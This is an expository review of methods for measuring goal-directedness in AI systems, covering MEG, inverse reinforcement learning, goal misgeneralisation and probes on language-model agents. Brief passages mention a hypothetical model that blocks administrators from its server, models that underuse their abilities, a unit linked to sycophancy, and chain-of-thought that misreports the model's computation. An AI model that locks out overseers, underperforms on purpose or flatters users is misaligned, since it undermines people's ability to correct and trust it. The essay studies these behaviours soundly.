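In an invented example, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of five blocks. Towers of randomly chosen blocks average 15 cm. The model measures well enough to average 17 cm, but its towers actually average 16 cm, so its score is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5. A second model that measures less accurately, and could average at most 16 cm, gets a score of 1 if its towers also average 16 cm.

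In the real experiment, the blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high. A model could measure any block as often as it liked, but each reading had a typical error of 10%. To find out how well a model could measure, the researchers first asked it only to estimate the height of one block. They then simulated 10,000 towers by adding errors as large as the model's own to the true heights and picking the two blocks that seemed tallest. They used the average height of these towers as their estimate of how tall a tower the model could build.

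In the first of three more tasks, the model knew the blocks' heights and had to divide them into two towers as equal in height as possible. In the second, it also had to build the towers, while a random action replaced one action in five and one message in five included an irrelevant Wikipedia passage. The third combined building the towers with measuring the blocks. Everitt and colleagues gave all the tasks to eight models: Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, and Claude 3.5 Haiku and 3.7 Sonnet. Each model had 30 runs per task, with three, four and five blocks.

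Most of the models did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. They seemed to fall slightly short on the two tasks that involved measuring, but the gap was within the margin of error. All eight models took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then continued without taking more.

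More skilled models did not necessarily score higher. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o could build a given pair of towers almost perfectly, but when they also had to choose the towers, they did no better than the other models, so they scored lower. The ranking of the models was roughly the same on all four tasks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results on the first task, but they were still well below its estimated ability. Telling it that its answer didn't matter made its results worse.

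Everitt and colleagues tested whether models do worse on a larger task simply because it involves more text. They took the Gemini models through the steps of the larger task one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better than when they had to manage the whole task themselves, so the amount of text was not the main reason they did worse.

It is harder to exclude a competing goal. Developers may have trained these models to give short answers and finish quickly, and a model that stops measuring after one reading could be pursuing that goal very effectively. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this and say that they measure only how far a model pursues the goal it was given. They also assume that the small tasks bring out a model's full ability. If a model made little effort on those tasks too, they would underestimate its ability and its score would be too high.

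The experiment excluded reasoning models because they often made up the environment's replies. It supports the claim that effort can be measured separately from ability, but it is weaker evidence of how much effort current models make, because developers have since replaced all eight models tested with much more capable ones.

### What the scores miss without variation

The robot that always goes right is a useful check on these measures. Suppose the robot can find the charger at either end, and the tester counts only its first move in each of ten runs. For the method of Orseau and colleagues, the device rules cannot refer to the charger.

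| Measure | Charger always at cell 9 | Charger at cell 9 in half the runs and at cell 1 in the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues: odds of device against charger-seeking agent | 1 to 1 | 252 to 1 |
| MacDermott and colleagues: MEG for reaching the charger | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Everitt and colleagues: use of abilities | 1 | 0 |

In the training arrangement, two of the measures give this robot the highest possible score for seeking the charger, and the other is inconclusive. The mathematics can't make up for arrangements the tester left out. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that their score could be computed under deliberate changes to the environment, as Kenton and colleagues do. But they criticise Kenton and colleagues' method because its result depends on which variables the tester treats as fixed features of the world, and because it is hard to apply in practice.

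The choice between the methods therefore depends mostly on what the tester can do. If she can change the results of the system's actions and let it learn about the change, she will learn most from Kenton and colleagues' method. If she has a simulator and a few suspected goals, she can calculate MEG for each goal. If she is testing a language model on a written task, she will probably want to measure ability separately, as Everitt and colleagues did.

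In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) aimed for a measure that is easier to compute. They generate some policies by optimising randomly chosen rewards and others completely at random, then train a classifier to tell them apart. A policy's score is the ratio of its probability under the first procedure to its probability under the second. In small random environments with ten states, the most useful clue was whether a policy stayed in the same state, which optimised policies did less often. This clue is reasonable on average, but it would lower the score of a robot whose goal was to stay on its charger.

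Newer work mostly varies the test conditions or measures more properties. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) first checks an agent's abilities, then changes its environment in controlled ways and gives it tasks with several goals, to see whether its pursuit of a goal carries over. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes FIT-Eval, a protocol Chiappetta and Mahari published the same year. It grades a system on purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence. For purpose, evaluators check whether the system keeps to its goal when instructions are ambiguous or when someone tries to redirect it. This tests persistence, which a system could show with any of several goals.

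*Math for AI safety* (2026) states that mathematicians have not yet defined "goal" and "belief" precisely enough to measure them in an AI system. In the meantime, it recommends an observational measure, the *time horizon*, which is the highest task difficulty at which a system still succeeds about half the time. The time horizon is easier to obtain than any of the scores above, but it combines ability and effort, which Everitt and colleagues were careful to separate.

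### Whether any measure can be objective

Rajcic and Søgaard use several variations on the mouse and the cheese to argue against objective measurement. The simplest raises the same difficulty as Scheffler's 1950s example of a cat at an empty mousehole. If there is no cheese, every route is equally good, so a mouse that pursues cheese can't be distinguished from one that wanders about. They conclude that, without further conditions, the definition counts any agent as goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence.

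MacDermott and colleagues had already proved that a system scores zero for any utility function it cannot affect. If every policy earns the same utility, the most random way to earn it is to choose at random. Random choice is then the only model policy, and it is also the baseline against which the model's predictions are measured, so the score is zero. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest score available in that situation, so it doesn't show that the mouse has no goal. This is true, but a score of zero bits is not evidence of a goal in any situation, so it gives no reason to say that the mouse is directed at the cheese.

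Their reply is stronger against a score that is a fraction of the best possible result. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that the method of Everitt and colleagues might work in such cases because it allows for limited abilities. But without any cheese, the actual, random and best results are all equal, so the formula gives 0 divided by 0.

In another example, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard think that the theorem may not apply here, because one could say that the mouse's choices lead to different states that happen to have the same utility. The theorem as stated would not cover that case, but its proof requires only that the utilities be equal, so the score is still zero. If the utility function also rewarded getting there quickly, it would represent a different goal, and the score could be positive because the mouse's choices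 could matter.

These replies leave part of the problem unsolved, because a mouse that searches every corner for missing cheese also scores zero for getting cheese, although it may want it badly. MacDermott and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness doesn't show that an agent lacks it. The tester can include runs in which there is cheese to find, so that the score over all the runs reflects how the mouse behaves when it has a chance of getting some.

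The objection about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. Any goal described by a list of conditions can be made into a different goal by adding another condition. Rajcic and Søgaard also mention a language model that blocks administrators' access to the server it runs on. The model might be protecting itself or applying a security rule too strictly, and the difference matters a great deal to whoever has to decide how to respond.

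In reply to the charge that goals are only an interpretation, *The Veto Variable* argues that the measure makes the interpretation explicit, because every score is relative to a stated utility function. Two people who disagree about the mouse's goal can therefore each write down a goal and compare scores. But the measure can't provide a complete list of candidate goals, so the best-scoring goal on any list may still be the wrong one.

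*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) raises a related worry that inferring agency from outward behaviour alone is circular, because behaviour then becomes what we mean by agency. This is a fair criticism of anyone who defines an agent as a system with a high score. A tester can avoid the circularity by treating the score as a prediction. She finds the utility function that best fits some of the runs, then checks whether it also predicts the others, preferably in new arrangements.

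Rajcic and Søgaard's strongest case involves two mice that can see each other and move at the same time. The best move for each depends on what the other will do. If one mouse turns away from the cheese, the other has to decide whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The measures developed by Orseau, MacDermott, Everitt and their colleagues all assume a single system in an environment that doesn't reason about that system. Methods from game theory can handle two players, but they require assumptions about how the players reason, and the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

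A tester can partly get round this by fixing one mouse's policy and treating that mouse as part of the environment. She can then score the other mouse as before, and repeat the test with a different partner. But this only shows how a mouse pursues cheese alongside partners that don't learn. When both mice keep adapting to each other, as AI agents that negotiate or work in teams may, none of these scores reliably shows what either is pursuing.

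Rajcic and Søgaard are willing to treat the scores as useful tools if researchers state the assumptions and keep to suitable settings. But they would rather put many agents into a realistic simulation and observe features such as persistence, without first deciding what any agent's goal is. They admit that a simulation that is realistic today may not be for long, because people will use AI agents in new ways. Observers would also have to decide what the agents are persisting *in*. An agent that tries one locked door after another is persistent if we describe it as trying to get in, but not if we describe it as trying to open the first door, because it gave up on that door after one attempt.

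## Telling apart goals that fit the same behaviour

An agent can score equally high for seeking its charger and for seeking the lamp above it. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, a branch of machine learning, an observer tries to work out which goal an agent is pursuing. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer chooses a reward function and training produces a policy. The observer instead starts with the policy and looks for a reward function that the policy would maximise. This inferred function is a utility function in the earlier sense and need not match the reward used in training.

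Engineers use the method to teach machines tasks such as driving, where good behaviour is easier to show than to define. Skalse and Abate point out in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that, for teaching, the inferred reward need not match what the demonstrator really wanted, as long as the machine learns the task. But the match is very important if we want to explain the demonstrator's behaviour.

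Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the problem in 2000 and worked out exactly which reward functions fit the policy of an agent that always acts optimally. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate their result. A reward function R fits if and only if, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here P_π holds the probabilities of moving between states under the agent's policy, and P_a holds the corresponding probabilities if the agent takes action a instead. I is the identity matrix, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. The inequality means that the agent could not gain by taking a different action once, in any state, and then returning to its policy.

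The algebra is simpler for the robot on the row of nine cells. Suppose a run ends when the robot reaches either end, and that it values the charger at C, the lamp at L and the right-hand end of the row at E. In training, going right brings C + L + E and going left brings nothing. Both ends are four steps away, so the discount makes no difference. Going right is therefore optimal whenever C + L + E is at least 0. This holds if the robot's only goal is the charger, if its only goal is the lamp, or if the charger has negative value (C = −3) but the right-hand end has a larger positive value (E = 5). It also holds if all three values are 0. A reward function that is zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes no move worse than another.

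Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function that makes the agent's actions better than the alternatives by the widest margin, with a deduction for large rewards. Suppose we apply this rule to the robot and limit each number to between −1 and 1. With a small deduction, the rule sets all three numbers at 1, which would mean that the robot wants everything at that end of the row. The rule sets them all at 0 if the deduction is large, and neither result is based on evidence about the lamp.

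### What an agent wants and how well it plans

Real agents make mistakes, and an observer may not know how many. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what the observer can infer in that case. In the paper, a *planner* is whatever turns a reward function into a policy, and it includes the agent's skill, biases and blunders. To explain a policy, the observer has to find both a planner and a reward function.

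Even if an observer knows what an agent would do in every possible situation, she can't work out its reward function from this knowledge alone, because for any reward function there is a planner that would turn it into the observed policy.

Suppose the robot has passed every test so far. It goes to the charger at either end and makes the detour when the door is shut. At least three explanations fit this behaviour.

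| | Value of charging | How it chooses | Charger at 9 | Charger at 1 | Charger at 9, door at 7 shut until a visit to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good planner that wants the charger | 1 | Highest expected reward | right | left | left |
| Perfect anti-planner that hates the charger | −1 | Lowest expected reward | right | left | left |
| Rule-follower that wants nothing | 0 | Follows a built-in rule for the shortest route to the charger | right | left | left |

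Unlike "seeks the charger" and "always goes right", these three explanations imply the same moves in every arrangement, so no further experiment on the robot's behaviour will tell them apart.

Someone who wants to help the robot should bring the charger closer if its goal is to charge, but take it away if its goal is to avoid charging. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a helper who maximises a reward function only because it fits the robot's behaviour can't rule out a loss at least half as bad as the worst possible.

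Preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. We can turn a program for the good planner into one for the anti-planner by adding two minus signs, one to the reward and one to the planner, so the two programs are about equally long. The rule-follower's program consists of the policy and a reward of zero. Any other explanation must also contain enough information to generate the policy, so its program can't be much shorter.

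They also conjecture that the explanation of a human being most of us would accept is much longer than these. It would have to specify our biases in detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They argue for this but don't prove it. The conjecture probably doesn't hold for the robot, since "it wants the charger and plans well" is very short. But the anti-planner's description is just as short, so we still can't use simplicity to choose between them.

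The perfect anti-planner is easy to dismiss on other grounds. By Malcolm's principle about wanting, a state that brings the robot to its charger unless something prevents it does not count as hating the charger. An engineer who found that the robot always picks the lowest number in a table of costs would not conclude that it plans badly. Armstrong and Mindermann would call the basis for this dismissal a *normative assumption*, an assumption about wants and rationality that observation alone can't supply. They don't object to such assumptions and think people rely on them whenever they judge each other's motives.

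Partial failures are harder to interpret. Suppose the robot goes to the lamp instead of the charger in one run out of five. It may want only the charger and sometimes go to the lamp by mistake, or it may also like the lamp a little. We can't tell which is true from the meaning of "want".

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that looking inside the agent may help. In their example, Alice calls with a strong hand in a poker game against Bob. She may want his money and think, based on her cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his confident play, that he has the better hand. If Alice were a computer program, her code would show whether she had estimated her chances from her cards or from Bob's play. We would still have to check that the variable called "cards" represents the cards.

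### Choosing the environments

Amin and Singh avoid the problem of the planner by assuming that the agent always acts optimally. They distinguish two reasons why an observer may be unable to identify a reward function. *Representational unidentifiability* arises because some changes to a reward function never affect the agent's choices. If we add 5 to the reward of every state, or double every reward, the agent behaves as before. *Experimental unidentifiability* arises when two reward functions would lead to different choices in some environments, but not in those tried so far. An experimenter can remove it by testing the agent in other environments.

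The robot example shows how quickly this can work. Suppose the robot goes left when the charger is at cell 1 and the lamp is at cell 9. Then C is at least L + E. If it also goes left when both are at cell 1, C + L is at least E, and if it goes right when only the lamp is at cell 1, C + E is at least L. Together with the result from training, these imply that C is at least |L| + |E|, so the charger matters to the robot at least as much as the lamp and the right-hand end combined, whether it likes or dislikes them. Setting all three values to zero would also fit the robot's behaviour, but Amin and Singh exclude that case because an agent that wants nothing may do anything.

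To measure how much the lamp matters, the experimenter needs finer choices. Amin and Singh describe a procedure for someone who can make any action lead from any state to any other:

1. She groups the states in pairs and lets the agent either stay where it is or switch to the other state in the pair. Each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best state, so nine cells take four experiments. She finds the worst state in the same way.
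2. She calls the best state 1 and the worst 0. In every other state, she offers the agent a choice between staying and a gamble on those two. If staying in cell 5 is worth 0.3 to the robot, it will accept a 50% chance of the best state and refuse a 25% chance, so she learns that cell 5 is worth between 0.25 and 0.5. Each further gamble halves the range, and after ten gambles it is about a thousandth wide.

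The experimenter can test all the states at once, so the number of experiments she needs grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the error she will accept.

Few experimenters can control an agent's surroundings this much. In a simulation, Amin and Singh limited themselves to building walls in a grid of 100 squares. The agent's reward was 10 for one square, 1 for each of five others and nothing for the rest. With a single maze, even the best of the many settings they tried misestimated the reward of at least one square by more than 5. They effectively reduced this error by using a series of mazes, choosing each to exclude as many of the remaining reward functions as possible.

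All of this depends on strong assumptions. The agent must act optimally in every environment, which requires understanding each new one. Its reward function must depend only on its current state and stay the same across experiments. The experimenter must know how each environment works and how strongly the agent discounts the future. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* judges such assumptions unlikely to hold for agents built on language models. This seems right, because such agents make mistakes, and changing the environment also changes the text the model reads, which may change the agent's goal.

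### A wrong model of the agent

Skalse and Abate analysed how a wrong assumption about the way an agent chooses actions affects the reward function an observer infers. They considered three standard models. An *optimal* agent always takes a best action. A *Boltzmann-rational* agent takes better actions with higher probability, like the model policies used in MEG. An agent that follows *maximal causal entropy* balances getting reward against keeping its choices random. For each model, they asked which agents an observer could wrongly describe with it and still, with unlimited data, infer a reward function that has the same best policies as the true one.

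If she assumes optimality, any error in that assumption can mislead her. With the Boltzmann model, she can still identify the best policies for any agent that sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often. If she also wants to know how the agent ranks the other policies, she can be wrong only about how reliably it picks the best action. With the third model, she can likewise be wrong only about how much weight the agent gives to randomness.

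None of the three models is reliable if the observer has the wrong discount factor or is wrong about where actions lead. In an invented example, an agent values object Y a quarter as much as object X, and its discount factor is 0.8. It goes to Y when Y is seven steps nearer, because 0.8⁷ is 0.21, which is less than a quarter. When Y is only six steps nearer, it goes to X, because 0.8⁶ is 0.26. An observer who knows the discount factor concludes that Y is worth between 0.21 and 0.26 times as much as X. If she assumes a factor of 0.9, she gets between 0.48 and 0.53, about twice the true value.

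She may not notice her two errors, because they cancel out whenever the agent chooses between distances. But they show up in other choices. For example, if she offers the agent either Y for certain or a one-in-three chance of X, both at the same distance, she will expect it to take Y, but it will gamble on X.

Skalse and Abate stress that their results require *exactly* the same best policies. An observer with a slightly wrong discount factor will presumably infer a nearly correct reward function.

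### What behaviour reveals about new settings

An observer may not need to know an agent's goal if she can show that the agent won't do anything dangerous. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask when past behaviour lets her rule out an action in a new setting. They assume that the agent maximises a utility she can measure, and that it is *grounded*, meaning it is right about the results of each decision in its training environment. Its beliefs about other environments may still be wrong, and she can't see them.

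In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B. In training, 40% of patients have high blood pressure. Treatment A works for all of these patients and treatment B for half. A clinic now wants to use the system for people who take a second drug that keeps their blood pressure high. Which treatment will the system choose?

The answer depends on what the system believes would happen to the other 60% of patients if they had high blood pressure, a situation nobody saw in training. It may believe that A would work for all of them, or for none, and the same goes for B. So it may expect A to work for between 40% and 100% of the clinic's patients, and B for between 20% and 80%. Because these ranges overlap, the observer cannot rule out either choice.

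Suppose instead that 80% of the training patients had high blood pressure and the treatments worked equally well for them. The system would then have to expect at least 80% success from A and at most 60% from B, so the observer could rule out B. In general, the more often the new conditions occurred in training, the more she can rule out. Data from several environments also help. But Bellot and colleagues proved that if she and the system know only that blood pressure will behave differently in some unspecified way, she can't rule out anything, however much data she has.

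The charger was never at cell 1 during the robot's training. Even an observer who knew that the robot wants to charge could not rule out a move to the right, because the robot may believe that chargers work only at cell 9.

She also has to assume that the agent pursues the utility she measured. The medical AI might use its own standard of health, which usually but not always agrees with the official test. On the original data, A's expected success rate is at worst 0.4 lower than B's. If the AI counts at least 90% of officially healthy results as healthy, Bellot and colleagues can guarantee only that A's rate is at worst 0.64 lower. If she knows nothing about how the two standards are related, the bound is 1, the largest difference possible, so it guarantees nothing.

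### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration that a trained agent can pursue the wrong thing uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to play it from the pixels on the screen, using 100,000 computer-generated levels and 200 million time steps. The coin gave the only reward, which was 10, and was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

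Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They called this *goal misgeneralisation*, where an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but seems to use them for something other than what its training rewarded.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it quite often, so the share of coins collected needs to be compared with a baseline. In a later repeat of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may mean only that the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava and not getting stuck.

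Varying the coin's position in training largely solved the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent did much better when the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level also went for coins everywhere else. More variety was needed in a maze game where the agent had to find cheese. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese randomly within a region in the top right corner, and the agent kept relying on the corner until the region was quite large.

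These results fit Amin and Singh's analysis. Like the robot's charger, the coin never moved in the original training, so the reward could not favour "get the coin" over "go right". What the agent learned then depended on which goal was easier for the network to learn. In another maze, an agent trained to reach a yellow line was given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, although nothing in the reward had made colour more important than shape.

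### A different goal or a cue

The coin experiment shows that the agent was not pursuing the coin. It is much weaker evidence that the agent had another goal, because the agent may have followed the rule "move right and jump over whatever is in the way", which is a dependence law.

Langosco and colleagues tested whether the agent was heading for the wall at the end of the level or just going right, by making a wall that it could pass through. In all 114 runs where it reached this wall, it went through and kept going right, so the wall was not its goal. Rajcic and Søgaard would point out that it matters here how finely we describe a goal, because "reach the end" and "go as far right as possible" had meant the same thing until then. During training, a second part of the network, the *critic*, had learned to estimate how much reward was still to come. Its estimate was highest just before the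 wall, so reading the agent's goal from those estimates would have given the wrong answer.

But the rule "move right" also implies going through the wall. Under Langosco and colleagues' definition, goal misgeneralisation requires the agent description to predict the behaviour in the new environment better than the device description does, as in the method of Orseau and colleagues. Langosco and colleagues made this comparison only for scripted paths on a small grid, not for the agent that played CoinRun. For a path that took the shortest route to the goal's old position, they calculated a probability of 0.9999 that it was an agent's. However, none of the devices they considered could use its position on the grid, so the result doesn't exclude a rule such as "go up and right".

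A better test would require a detour, as the door at cell 7 did for the robot. If the only route to the right-hand end of a level first leads a long way left, an agent that wants to reach the end should go left, provided it can see the route and has shown elsewhere that it can follow a similar one.

The same question arises for newer agents. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, on small mazes written out as text. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the door was removed, making the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards it. When there were two equally short routes and a key lay on one of them, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs.

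The model may have a weak preference for collecting keys, which shows mainly when collecting one has no downside. Or the letter that stands for a key may simply make it more likely to move in that direction, because keys are usually worth having in the games and stories it learned from. The experiment was not designed to separate these explanations, but a detour could do so here too. The researchers could put the useless key behind a wall, so that the path to it begins with a step away from it.

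## Evidence from inside language-model agents

Behaviour alone cannot distinguish a robot whose goal is to reach its charger from an anti-planner whose goal is to avoid it, but what each computes before it moves might. A tester may find an internal state that represents the goal, and then find that changing that state changes the agent's behaviour.

Such tests are possible on language models because anyone with a model's files can record and alter every number it computes. The model splits text into short pieces called *tokens* and processes them in a stack of *layers*. The numbers a layer produces for a token are called *activations*.

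### Reading a state and changing it

A *probe* is a small classifier that learns to read a piece of information from a network's activations. To find out whether an agent's activations carry information about where its charger is, the tester takes four steps:

1. She puts the charger in many different places and records the activations each time.
2. She trains the probe on some of these recordings to predict the charger's position.
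3. She tests it on the rest, including some where the lamp is nowhere near the charger. Otherwise the probe may be reading the lamp's position.
4. She compares its accuracy with what it could score without any information.

The last step is easy to neglect. On a row of nine cells with one charger, a probe that outputs "no charger here" for every cell is 89% accurate without locating the charger.

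A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the agent uses it. The wear on a robot's wheels carries information about how far it has travelled, though nothing in the robot reads it. Testing for use requires a different procedure:

1. The tester finds the pattern of activations that goes with "charger at cell 9" and the one that goes with "charger at cell 1".
2. She writes down which move the agent should make under each pattern if it uses the information.
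3. She leaves the charger at cell 9, swaps the first pattern for the second while the agent is running, and records its move.
4. She makes an equally large change that should not affect the move, to check that she isn't just disrupting the network.

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes a case where both procedures worked. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello and used probes to read from its activations which squares held black or white tiles. When they replaced the activation pattern for a black tile on e4 with the pattern for a white one, the network's moves fit a white tile better than a black one.

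### From beliefs to goals

The Othello network's state is something like a belief about the board. Chalmers stresses that a belief and a goal can have the same content, so finding that a system represents a war doesn't show whether it believes one has broken out or aims to start one. Finding only that a concept is active shows even less, since "kill" and "humans" are both active in a system that represents the instruction not to kill humans.

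He therefore proposes interpreting AI systems in terms of *propositional attitudes*, such as believing or wanting something to be the case. The long-term aim is a *thought log*, a running record of a system's most important attitudes. For a chess program, the log might list the goal of winning, a confidence of 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 would win, the resulting goal of making that move, and the move itself. A fuller log would also include the system's reasons for each attitude and the mechanism behind it.

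The project has a precedent in philosophy. David Lewis asked in 1974 how someone who knew all the physical facts about a man called Karl could work out what Karl believes, wants and means. In Donald Davidson's 1973 version of the problem, the person had only facts about behaviour to work from. Nobody knows all the physical facts about a human being, but engineers have nearly all the corresponding facts about a language model.

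According to Chalmers, most theories of what an internal state represents rely on the information it carries, how the system uses it, or both. The two procedures above test for information and use separately. Chalmers's use condition for desire is, roughly, that a system desires an outcome if it acts in ways that would bring the outcome about if its beliefs were true. This is very close to Bennett's purposive law.

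The information half is harder to apply to goals, because the tester needs to know the correct answer for each recording to train a probe. For the charger's position, she can check where the charger was, but the agent's goal is the very thing she is trying to find out. Chalmers says it is not obvious how to extend probing to goals without some independent source of information about them.

Chalmers considers whether other methods could avoid this problem. In 2024 Templeton and colleagues analysed Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that redescribed the model's activations using 34 million units, few of them active at once. One unit responded mainly to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified its activity, Claude talked obsessively about the bridge. This is good evidence that the model represents the bridge, because the unit both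 carries information about the bridge and affects what the model says. Another unit was active when the model was being sycophantic, but Chalmers points out that one can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy. Such a unit may mark a habit of flattering people rather than the goal of doing so.

A model's written reasoning is only partial evidence of its goals, though it can look like a ready-made thought log. Chalmers points out that the written reasoning is often an inaccurate account of what the model computed and is likely to leave out important attitudes.

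### An early classifier

In 2024 Xu and Rivera tried to detect goal-directedness from activations without specifying any goal. They reasoned that an agent whose rewards are rare has to look further ahead than one with constant feedback, so its policy is more likely to be goal-directed. To imitate this difference in a language model, they fine-tuned copies of Meta's LLaMA-2-7B on school mathematics problems. The "sparse" version learned from its error on only one randomly chosen token in each text, and the "dense" version from its errors on every token. They then trained a classifier to tell the two versions apart by their activations.

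Xu and Rivera tested the classifier on models trained with a different set of mathematics problems. It rated the one-token models as the most sparse and the dense models as the least. Models that had learned from ten tokens per text ranked in between, although the classifier had not been trained on any such models. Xu and Rivera call these results preliminary.

The classifier had evidently found a trace of how the models were trained, and the trace carried over to new problems. The trace's connection with goals is much weaker. A robot rewarded only at the end of a long route has to learn a series of moves that lead there, but a language model that learns from one random token per text is still predicting the next token, with less feedback, and doesn't have to look further ahead. To connect the score with goals, someone would have to show that models with higher scores also do better on a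 behavioural test, such as a detour.

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that any probe of this kind can succeed, because different systems can pursue the same goal through very different internal states. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained probes to identify a network's task from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The probes did no better than chance, and Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks do not encode goals directly.

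That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. Two networks can store the same solution in different places, so it is harder to build a probe that works on hundreds of separately trained networks than one that works on a single network. The experiment also used the networks' weights, whereas most probes read activations while the network is running. Still, the result is a good reason to retrain a probe before using it on a different model.

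Their other objection is that part of a goal may lie outside the agent. A mouse may have learned to search for cheese while being aware only of looking for something yellow, so a probe for "cheese" would find nothing. But this is the same problem as the lamp and the charger. If the mouse also runs to odorless yellow blocks, the purposive law should refer to yellow things, and cheese belongs in the functional explanation of how the mouse came to seek them.

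### A language model on a grid

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), by Raghu Arghal and colleagues, combines tests of behaviour with probes. It studies GPT-OSS-20B, the model that sometimes fetched a useless key. The model saw the whole grid as text, with one letter for its position and another for the goal, and chose one step at a time. The grids were 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 cells a side and ranged from open floors to mazes without loops. For each combination of size and wall density, the model made ten runs on each of ten grids.

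The researchers measured the share of the agent's steps that lay on a shortest route. It fell from 97% on the smallest grids to 79% on the largest, and from 100% on open floors to 67% in the mazes. They then reflected each grid, rotated it by 90 degrees, exchanged its rows and columns, or swapped the start with the goal, all of which kept it equally difficult. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference.

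This result counts against any rule that favours a direction, such as "go right", because such a rule would do much better on some versions of a grid than on others. It does not count against "move towards the letter that marks the goal", which works equally well in every orientation. The mazes are better evidence against this second rule. In a maze without loops, only one of the four moves is correct at each point, so random choice would be correct 25% of the time, compared with the model's 67%. Some of the correct moves must have led away from the goal, and checking how often the model chose those moves would test the rule directly.

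In the prompt, the researchers instructed the model to go to the key, pick it up and then go to the door if a door blocked the way. The model always fetched the key first when the door was locked. It may have worked out what the goal required, which would be stronger evidence for a purposive law, or it may have followed the instruction. The researchers could test this by stating only that a key opens doors and leaving the model to infer the rest.

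When there was no door, the model sometimes went for the useless key, though nothing in its instructions explains why. Arghal and colleagues suggest that an association with keys from training was competing with the goal in the prompt. If so, this part of the behaviour depends on a cue. How far it counts against the purposive law depends on how the goal is defined. The model still reached its destination in 98.9% of the runs without a door, so "it does what is required to reach the goal in time" holds in almost all of them. But the prompt asked for the fewest possible steps, and "it does what is required to get there in the fewest steps" fails whenever the model goes out of its way for a key.

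The test with two equally short routes gives less clear evidence. The model usually took the route with the key, but this shows an attraction to keys only if it would have taken that route about half the time had there been no key. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key and 75.5% without it. With about 100 runs of each kind, a gap that small may be due to chance.

### What the probes found

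For the first probe, the researchers recorded activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had begun to reason. The probe took these activations and a cell's coordinates and predicted the cell's contents. On 11-by-11 grids, a small two-layer network identified 75.7% of cells correctly, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. It recognised the goal square 83% to 99% of the time, depending on grid size, but tended to label neighbouring squares as the goal too. Its best prediction of the goal's location was less than two steps off on average, even on the largest grids. It was worse at locating walls.

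After the model had written out its reasoning, the probe's overall accuracy dropped from 75% to 60%. Another probe tried to read the model's next ten moves together. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time before the reasoning and 66.5% afterwards. The earlier activations were better for reading five or more moves in a row. From them, the probe got all of the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases, while random guessing would do so in about 0.1%. However, a probe could beat random guessing just by learning that routes often run straight. Arghal and colleagues conclude that reasoning shifts the model from a rough map and a longer plan towards its next step.

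The researchers also used the decoded map to check whether false beliefs about the grid could explain the model's wrong moves. Averaged over the grid sizes, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. The researchers infer that many of the model's errors come from an imprecise representation of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

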